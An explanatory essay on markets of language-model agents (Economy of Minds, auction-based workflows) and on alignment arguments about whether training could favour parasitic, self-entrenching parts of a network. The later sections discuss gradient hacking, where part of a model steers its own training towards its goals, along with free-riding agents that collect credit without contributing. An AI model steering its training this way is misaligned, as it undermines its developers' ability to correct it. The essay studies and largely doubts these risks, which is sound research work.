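*Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (Zhuge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed an economy in which language models would pay one another for services. Schmidhuber, a co-author, had introduced conserved credit in 1987. The experiments used groups of up to 129 models that solved tasks by discussing them, without payments or learning. On a test of questions about images, a group of five models scored 67.4 per cent, against 60.3 per cent for the best single model.

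In the proposed Economy of Minds, each member would start with some money, pay rent and disappear if it went bankrupt. It could hire others under contracts written in ordinary language, and another language model might judge whether a contract was valid. A wealthy member could create offspring and give them part of its money, so the total amount of money stayed the same.

Contracts would address a problem with the bucket brigade, in which Holland's lever-pulling rule pays every rule that posts "pull". Under a contract, it could pay only the supplier it had hired to move the robot, but the system would still have to establish whether the supplier had done the work. Zhuge and colleagues leave disputes to a central authority, which would need the kind of understanding that Miller and Drexler's encapsulated accounts were designed not to require.

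Members of such an economy would also decide when to spend, which could interrupt the flow of credit. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a town with a fixed money supply, where 100 language-model agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices. The researchers gave 5,000 Nepalese rupees to each of 20 agents, and those agents still held 96.7 per cent of it 311 time steps later. The simulation didn't select agents by reward, so it doesn't test the 2023 proposal. But if a successful agent in a contract economy saved this much of its income, little would reach the agents that had helped it.

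### How Economy of Minds works

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a working system with the same name and much simpler payments. They based it on the Hayek machine, which Baum (1999) presented in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* as a way to give each agent a motive to improve the whole system's performance.

All agents in a run usually share one language model, whose weights never change. They differ only in their prompts, the written instructions that the model follows. One part of an agent's prompt says when it should offer to act, and another says what to do. Each agent also has an account and a fixed bid. A step goes as follows:

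1. Every agent uses the language model to judge whether the current situation calls for its help.
2. Among those that offer to act, the one with the highest bid wins.
3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first winner pays the system.
4. The winner acts, for example by proposing a calculation or searching a database.

When the task ends, the last agent to act receives the reward. Every agent pays rent from time to time, and the system removes agents that run out of money. It creates new agents by asking a language model to vary the prompt of the richest agent or correct the prompt of a failed one.

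When a new agent first offers to act, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid and never changes it, so every new agent acts at least once. Qi and colleagues also tried bids chosen by the language model, equal bids for all agents, and bids proportional to wealth as in Holland's system, but fixed bids worked best. They note that this result fits Baum's finding that adjustable bids can cause speculative bubbles.

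Fixed bids can still come to reflect value through selection. An agent that bids more than it earns eventually goes broke. If an agent bids much less than it earns, a newcomer can bid slightly more and still make a profit, so successive newcomers raise the winning bid. Qi and colleagues prove that winning bids in a recurring situation approach the value of the best available agent. The proof assumes that average payoffs stay the same over time and that the system always has some chance of creating a nearly ideal agent. The first assumption is strong because an agent's payoff includes the next agent's bid, which changes as agents come and go.

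### Results in mathematics and finance

For the main mathematics test, Qi and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, and MATH, a collection of competition problems. Planner agents proposed a step, executors carried it out and verifiers checked it. Each agent could write only a short passage per turn. The agents trained on 100 problems, from the easiest level to the hardest.

The group solved 15.9 per cent of the test problems before training. After training, its mean score was 43.9 per cent and its best run scored 57.0 per cent. One complete agent, which used the same language model without the length limit, had a published score of 51.9 per cent, 8 points above the group's mean. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute where some of the researchers work, gives the 57 per cent but not the mean.

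The low starting score also makes the improvement look larger. The complete agent's score of 51.9 per cent shows that the language model could already solve many of these problems when it wrote out a full solution, so training may have mostly restored abilities that the short turns and separate roles had taken away. Doing that without a central coordinator would still be an achievement, but the result doesn't show that a market gets more out of a language model than a single agent does.

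In the finance test, agents answered questions about companies, and each could use only one of four tools, such as a web search or a search of company filings. The table shows how performance changed when Qi and colleagues altered the economy in either test.

| Test | Version | Mean (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | One complete agent | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| MATH | Economy of Minds | 43.9 | 57.0 |
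| MATH | Rent 10 times higher | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| MATH | Reward cut to a fifth | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| MATH | Reward 4 times higher | 40.9 | 47.0 |
| Finance | One complete agent | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Finance | Economy of Minds | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Finance | No auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Finance | No copying of successful agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| Finance | No correction of failed agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |

In finance, the market beat the complete agent by an average of 7.5 points, which is only one or two questions on a 20-question test. Removing the auction lowered the mean by 4.5 points, or about one question, whereas removing either method of rewriting prompts lowered it by 19 points or more. The experiment therefore supports rewriting prompts much more strongly than it supports the auction.

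Economy of Minds also did well on three other tasks. On open-ended science questions it averaged 8.5 per cent, against 1.8 per cent for another system that improves its own agents. Its designs for running neural networks on a chip scored 39.3 on a measure of energy use and delay (lower is better), against 43.1 for a complete agent. It also found cheaper ways to send data between cloud computing centres than a program that evolves code did. John reports that the team still plans to compare markets with single models given the same computing budget. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no published independent replication.

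### Specialists and a generalist

Qi and colleagues tested whether one agent with every tool would take over the finance market. They added such a generalist to the specialists and let the population evolve. Generalists briefly multiplied around the eleventh and twelfth training tasks, then fell back to one. The agents that searched company filings and those that searched the web each increased to roughly five to eight.

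They attribute this to changes in the prompts. The filings specialists' prompts gained precise checks, such as whether a figure covers the right fiscal period and the whole company, while the generalist's prompt collected broad advice about being thorough and consistent. They argue that the narrower instructions made the specialists more valuable in the situations where those instructions applied.

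The entry rule may also have helped prevent a monopoly. A new specialist outbids the generalist in the first auction they both enter and keeps the higher bid afterwards, even if it does no better work. Because the generalist's bid is fixed, it can regain that business only if the specialist goes broke or the generalist's descendants enter with higher bids. The test therefore shows that access to every tool didn't produce a monopoly in this market, but not why.

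Some roles became less necessary as the prompts improved. In the science task, one early success took ten steps, including three by verifiers. A later one needed only a planner, an executor and an agent that wrote the answer. By then the executor's prompt included checks that verifiers had previously done. Verifiers were still available but judged that they weren't needed.

### Newcomers with outside money

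Economy of Minds keeps Baum's chain of sales but relaxes several of his other rules.

| | Hayek3 | Economy of Minds |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's bid | Calculated for each state | Fixed on entry |
| A newcomer's first bid | Whatever its program returns, up to its wealth | Slightly above every competing bid |
| A newcomer's starting money | Taken from its creator | Added by the system |
| When the system removes an agent | Wealth falls below its starting capital | Wealth runs out |
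| Regular charge | Tax on computing | Rent |

The published procedure gives a new agent starting money without deducting anything from its parent, unlike the 2023 proposal and Baum's rules. Suppose a new agent starts with 200 and bids 51 to beat an established agent that bids 50. If its work is useless and no other agent buys the result, it loses 51 each time it acts. After three losses it has paid 153 of outside money to the agents that acted before it, and the fourth loss bankrupts it. Hayek3 would have removed it after the first loss, at its creator's expense.

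The training procedure limits the damage. If any agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system removes it, restores the other agents' balances to what they were before the task, and runs the task again. The seller therefore keeps the newcomer's first three payments but not the fourth.

In Baum's experiments, outside money quickly ended cooperation, but Economy of Minds improved despite it. The fixed entry bids are a likely reason. A newcomer to Economy of Minds pays only slightly more than an established agent would have paid, whereas a newcomer to Hayek could spend all its starting money on a worthless state. Rent also removes money from the economy.

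### Parasites that the proofs don't rule out

Qi and colleagues discuss malicious agents only in theory. They define a malicious agent as one that always bids more than it earns, and prove that it eventually goes broke. They also consider groups of agents that cooperate to gain money. Payments within a group cancel out, so a group that loses money to outsiders disappears. A group that at least breaks even with outsiders may survive, and could become a monopoly.

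A parasite in this sense needn't be malicious. Suppose a verifier with a bid of 50 approves every calculation without checking it, and an answer-writing agent then pays 52 for the approved work. The verifier gains 2 each time. The answer-writing agent can't offer less for unchecked work, because its bid is fixed. It can only decline to act, and only if its prompt enables it to recognise that the calculation is unchecked. If enough answers are right anyway, it earns enough to keep operating and keeps paying the verifier.

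The careless rule that pulled the lever without checking had the same fault. A better answer-writing prompt could remove it, but the system has to generate that prompt first. No experiment in the main text or the appendices tests free-riding agents or compares the economy with a version that conserves money. The results show that a market with outside money can improve, but not how many of its members contribute or what conservation would change.

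### Markets without clones

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, applied the auctions that Chang's group had studied to language models with different owners. They argue that clones are unrealistic in such a market. When two clones bid truthfully, the winner pays exactly what the world is worth to it, so it makes no profit and its owner has no reason to take part. An owner also has no reason to create a competitor by cloning its own agent.

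Inside a single learning system, the designer can create the clones, as Chang's group did. Zero profit would still be a problem there if agents had to pay rent or taxes, because an agent that only breaks even on its sales would eventually go broke.

Without competition, the market fails in the opposite way. A sole buyer offers as little as possible, so the previous agent may not recover the cost of running its language model. Gemp and colleagues confirmed this failure in an artificial task. They therefore studied markets whose agents can do similar work but differ in cost and reliability.

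Suppose an agent expects to sell its result for 100 and spends 10 running its language model, so the world is worth 90 to it. The world is worth 70 to its closest rival, which uses a more expensive model. In a first-price auction, the cheaper agent can bid 75, win and make a profit of 15. The previous owner receives 75, which is less than 90 but much more than it would get from a sole buyer. The closer the rival's costs are to the winner's, the more of the value the previous owner receives.

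The language models in these markets stay fixed, and each agent has a small neural network that learns how much to bid. Gemp and colleagues cite evidence that language models estimate their own costs and chances of success poorly. The network first estimates the value of the world to its agent, then sets how far below that value to bid. In one of the four learning methods Gemp and colleagues compare, the agent bids a smaller share of that value after a win and a larger share after a loss, so its bids tend to stay close to the rival's.

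They prefer the first-price auction that Chang's group had tried to improve on. With bids of 90 and 70, the marketplace would have to add 20 to each sale under the Vickrey scheme, and the credit-conserving version would pass less value back to earlier agents. They report that agents in these markets made profits and that the markets solved more tasks than centrally coordinated systems.

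## What these systems are taken to show about trained neural networks

The agents in a language-model market are separate competitors, each with its own balance in Economy of Minds, whereas a neural network consists of weights that a training procedure adjusts together. Even so, some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, ask whether training could favour parts of a network that keep themselves in place in ways that make the network worse at its training objective. Some of their arguments draw on Holland's parasites and on Eurisko's H59.

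Ordinary training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. For each weight, training calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Back-propagation calculates all the gradients in one pass from the output back to the input.

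### Back-propagation and the bucket brigade

Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) starts from classifier systems and their parasites. He writes that Holland's rules needed a fixed payment formula because they are tiny fragments of a thought process, and passing on credit correctly is a complex task in itself. A clever buyer, he says, might work out whom to pay without one.

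Demski calls back-propagation "essentially the correct version" of what the bucket brigade was meant to do. He compares Holland's approach to a company that promotes and fires individual employees, and the Pitt approach, which scores whole lists of rules, to customers choosing between companies. Like the Pitt approach, back-propagation starts from one score for the whole system, but it uses that score to compute a separate correction for each weight.

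In the lever example, the bucket brigade pays the honest supplier and the parasite 50 each when both post "pull". Removing the parasite would leave the reward at 100, but removing the honest supplier would lower it to an average of 20. Paying each for its effect on the reward would therefore give the parasite nothing and the honest supplier 80. Gradient training makes a similar comparison, but for small changes to a weight instead of the removal of a whole part.

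Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh reach the same connection starting from markets. In one of their designs, agents trade separate goods instead of the whole world. Suppose a miller gets three units of flour from each extra unit of grain, and flour sells for 2 a unit. The miller can offer up to 6 for each extra unit of grain. A farmer who gets half a unit of grain from each extra unit of fertiliser can offer up to 3 for that fertiliser. Each offer is the price of the output multiplied by the rate at which the input produces it. This is the chain rule of calculus, which back-propagation applies from the loss back to each weight.

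An input that has no effect on a buyer's output gets a price of zero, so a parasite would earn nothing by selling it to that buyer. The result assumes that the pattern of trade is fixed and that agents can predict the prices of what they make. Holland's rules did not predict prices and paid whichever rule had sent the message. For markets that pass a single good along one chain, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh credit the connection to a 2018 piece by John Wentworth.

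### Accounts, pay and survival

Parasites could thrive in the rule economies because each rule had a lasting account, its reward could differ from its contribution, and its survival depended on the account. The idle rule D, which took half of C's reward, relied on all three conditions.

In a network, a part whose output affects nothing has a gradient of exactly zero, so it neither grows nor multiplies. Many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step. Like CFS-C's head tax, this would slowly erase the idle part.

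Weights last from one step to the next, and Schmidhuber's neural bucket brigade used them as money. Under gradient training, however, a weight's size is not a balance that can offset later losses. Some training procedures keep a running average of recent gradients, but each gradient's influence fades quickly. If each step keeps 90 per cent of the old average, that influence halves in about seven steps.

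Gradient training matches credit to contribution more closely than Holland's systems do, but only for small changes. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two adjustable parts and the right total is 100. One part produces 100 and the other −20, so the total is 80. A small change to either output has the same effect on the total, so training raises both equally and stops at 110 and −10. This brings the loss to zero without making each part useful by itself, because the second still lowers the total and the first compensates for it.

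Each part of the network also receives a correction based on the whole error, much as CFS-C paid the whole reward to every active rule. If each correction removes a tenth of the error, two parts together remove 20 per cent. Eleven would remove 110 per cent, overshooting slightly, and with more than 20 the error would grow at every step. An overshoot in a network reverses the sign of the next correction, whereas the extra payments in CFS-C stayed in the rules' accounts. A smaller step size prevents overshooting.

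Neural networks differ most from these systems in how their parts survive. Ordinary training keeps every weight throughout, so no part can leave more copies than another. Selection occurs only if designers add it, for example by pruning, which removes small weights. Pruning by size might keep two parts that produce 50 and −50 because their weights are large, even though their outputs cancel out. If the pruning happens once, after training, it can't have helped make those weights large.

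These differences make deliberate obstruction difficult. If a part H interferes with another part X and raises the loss, a training step tends to weaken H, weaken the connection from H to X, and make X less sensitive to H, all at once. A rule in Holland's system could survive a bad period on its accumulated strength, but H has no such reserve. Nor is H protected if weakening it would cause a large loss several steps later. As long as weakening H lowers the loss now, the procedure still weakens it, because it uses only the present slope. Later steps then repair the damage.

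H can last if it lowers the loss on average. If it lowers the loss by 1 on nine examples in ten and raises it by 5 on the tenth, the average loss falls by 0.4, so training favours keeping it. H is then like an overgeneral rule in a classifier system. Training would also favour any change that switched H off on the tenth example, provided that the network could recognise that example and reach the change through a series of small improvements.

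### Barriers that grow

*Demons in Imperfect Search* (Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, 2020) compares gradient descent to a ball rolling down a hilly surface. The ball responds only to the slope beneath it, so a small bump can hide a steep drop. When two bumps push the ball in different directions, it follows one of them. Over time, it tends to travel beside bumps that steer it effectively and keep it away from competing bumps. Eventually, high walls confine it to a long, nearly flat channel.

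He calls such self-reinforcing patterns demons. They need an imperfect search, something that exploits the imperfection, and a feedback loop that strengthens whatever exploits it best. His evidence for them comes from outside machine learning. Living cells raise and lower the energy barriers between chemical states, which steers reactions towards making more cells. Managers choose actions that make them look good, and some of those actions change how the company evaluates managers.

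His other example is a gene that biases its own transmission and produces too many males. In a reply, Richard Ngo first objected that a surplus of males should create selection against the gene, but then found the explanation, which is that the gene can sit on the male sex chromosome. A male mouse with such a gene has only sons, and all of them carry it, so the gene leaves twice as many copies as a normal male sex chromosome does. If 1 per cent of males carry it and all males father equally many young, about 91 per cent of males carry it ten generations later, and only about 4 per cent of that generation's young are female.

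The table compares these cases with a rule and a weight.

| Part | What it accumulates | What it gains from | What its survival depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in Holland's system | Strength | Payments, whether or not it helped | Strength |
| Gene that produces only males | Copies | Its own transmission | Number of copies |
| Manager | Standing in the company | Looking good | The company's evaluation |
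| Weight in gradient training | Nothing beyond its current value | Nothing; its effect on the loss sets its next change | Nothing; training keeps every weight |

In each of the real cases, something copies itself or holds a position it can lose. The examples therefore show that selection among parts can damage the whole, as Holland's parasites did. They are weaker evidence about gradient training, which doesn't select among parts in this way. Wentworth's ball might still meet growing barriers without such selection, depending on the shape of the surface.

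Daniel Kokotajlo pressed this point in the replies by asking what distinguishes a demon from an ordinary local optimum, a dip that the search can't leave. He offered Eurisko's H59 as an example of a demon, then doubted that it was one, since he expected that Eurisko would have stayed stuck with H59 if left running forever. johnswentworth answered that for demons to form, bumps must compete, and a bump that steers the ball now must tend to keep steering it. He thought that a surface of unrelated random bumps would not produce demons, but he didn't know what properties a surface would need.

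Other replies questioned the comparison. Ngo argued that a self-reinforcing loop is not yet an optimiser, and that an account of demons should explain how they deliberately reinforce themselves. The commenter romeostevensit noted that real parasites draw energy from a host to maintain themselves, whereas the walls in the story draw none from the ball. Another, yongqli, pointed out that a program can return to an earlier saved state. A misleading surface can waste the program's time, but there is nothing for it to take. In Holland's economy, by contrast, the parasite at the lever took strength that the honest supplier would have received.

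The 2022 post *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* makes a related distinction. Gradient hacking is the idea that part of a model could steer the model's training towards that part's goals. The post compares this with the peacock's tail, which attracts mates but makes the bird easier prey. It argues that no agent deliberately enforces the preference for such tails. Evolution so strongly favoured a proxy that was easy to acquire and seemed useful that harmful traits came with it. A network could similarly settle into a poor solution because of where its training started, without any part of it acting to keep it there.

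### When the system learns from reward

So far the loss has come from examples with known answers. Demski thinks credit assignment is harder for a system that learns to act. A system can correct a wrong prediction towards what happened, but a reward doesn't show what a different action would have earned.

Policy-gradient methods, a common way to train such systems, credit each reward to all the actions that came before it. Good actions still get more credit on average, though the individual corrections are very noisy. In its simplest form, the correction resembles Westerdale's formula, which multiplies the reward by the difference between what the system did and what it was expected to do.

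This treats the idle rule D very differently than the bucket brigade does. Suppose a system posts a useless message half the time and receives a reward of 100 either way. Each time it posts the message, the weight for posting rises by 50 (100 × 0.5), and each time it doesn't, the weight falls by 50. The average change is zero, so the weight can drift up or down by chance, but it doesn't steadily rise just because the message was present when the reward arrived.

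Existing habits do have one advantage here, because the system's actions determine what it gets to learn from. Suppose action A earns 50 and action B earns 100. The average push towards B is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (100 − 50)

where p is the chance of choosing B. The result is 12.5 when p is a half and about 0.5 when p is 1 per cent. A system that already favours A therefore corrects itself 25 times more slowly, since it rarely tries B. This is the best reason to expect something like an entrenched rule in gradient training. But A still has no savings, and the average correction always favours B.

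Many systems reduce the noise with a critic, a learned estimate of future reward. An action gets credit when the estimate rises after it. If the critic overrates a state by 40, actions that lead there get undeserved credit, as rule h did from Westerdale's rule b. If the critic removes a tenth of the remaining error on each visit to that state, the error falls below 5 after 20 visits. This correction works only while the critic learns from actual rewards and the rest of the system can't alter the critic's estimates.

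Demski's main worry about parasites is that practical goals might corrupt a system's predictions if they could influence them. He suspects that learning to act requires two layers, a protected one that learns to predict and another that uses the predictions to choose actions. He cites the bucket brigade as a warning that credit assignment can let in parasites that destroy learning. Lenat had ended up with a similar division when he protected part of Eurisko's code. Demski finds the division unsatisfying because practical goals should affect which things a system learns to predict. He calls the essay "slightly crazy" and this part of it conjectural. The essay suggests where to look for parasites but doesn't show that trained networks contain them.

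He also discusses a later method of Schmidhuber's in which the learner decides when to evaluate its own changes. If the average reward during the evaluation is lower than the lifetime average, the learner undoes the changes. A change can't survive on earlier success alone, but the test can reject good changes. Demski's counterexample subtracts the elapsed time from every reward. A steady reward of 10 then becomes 9, 8, 7 and so on, so recent averages keep falling below the lifetime average whatever the learner has learned.

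### Networks rebuilt as markets

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a market can carry out the same calculation as a standard neural network. They turn each layer into an agent that buys the numbers the previous layer produced, applies its own weights to them and sells the result. Only agents that match the network's layers have any wealth, so no others can win. After the last layer acts, the market's output equals the network's.

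The theorem covers how the network calculates but not how it learns. Back-propagation changes the weights inside a layer, whereas learning in the market moves wealth between agents whose weights stay fixed. A finished network can be redescribed as a market even if its layers never had accounts or competed for income during training, so the theorem gives no reason to expect parasites in ordinary networks.

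Training by wealth would again require an account of each agent's money. In the proof, the final reward is the negative of the loss. A loss is normally never below zero, so no example would add money to the market, and the agents' total wealth could only fall unless new agents brought more. Adding a constant to the reward would fix this.

The larger obstacle is the search for good agents. A layer with only ten weights, each limited to ten values, has ten billion possible versions, and the market would have to try them as separate agents. Gradient training adjusts all ten weights at once. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, who report no experiments, acknowledge that blind enumeration is inefficient and that a market must store many more agents than the network has parts.

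They suggest combining the methods, for example by letting agents learn their own weights through back-propagation, or by using a market only to change the network's structure. They hope a market could then improve any aspect of a learning system, because with the right incentives a trader would profit from making a beneficial change. Baum made a similar promise for newcomers to Hayek, but it failed when owners bid too little. Agents in a combined system would have lasting accounts and survive according to their wealth, so the evidence from classifier systems would apply to it much more directly than to an ordinary network.

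### Several models with one reward

Developers can also train several language models together and give them all the same reward. Suppose a planner writes a plan and a solver answers the question. A solver that follows the plan is right 80 per cent of the time after a useful plan and 40 per cent after an empty one. A solver that ignores the plan is right 65 per cent of the time, whichever plan it receives.

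If the planner writes useful plans half the time, the solver succeeds 60 per cent of the time by following them and 65 per cent by ignoring them, so training pushes it to ignore them. As the solver gets better at ignoring plans, the planner's choices affect the reward less, and training pushes the planner less strongly towards useful plans. The pair can settle at 65 per cent with the planner contributing nothing, although full cooperation would give 80. If the planner improves first and writes useful plans more than 62.5 per cent of the time, training favours cooperation instead.

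The idle planner shares in every reward, as D did under full payment, but it has no balance to build up, leaves no copies, and on average gets no reinforcement for its idleness. If training slightly penalized each model for the length of its text, it would favour a planner that wrote less, since the idle planner's plans no longer affect the reward. This free-riding comes from two learners adapting to each other, and neither has to take anything from the other.

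An idle planner would not be good evidence about the parts of a single network either. The planner affects the solver only through the words it writes, and the shared reward gives both models the same score however much each contributed. By contrast, back-propagation within one network calculates how each part affects the loss through all the later parts. A later layer can still come to discard an earlier part's output, for instance by multiplying it by zero. The earlier part's gradient is then zero, but the multiplier has its own gradient, and training will move it away from zero if the discarded output would help.
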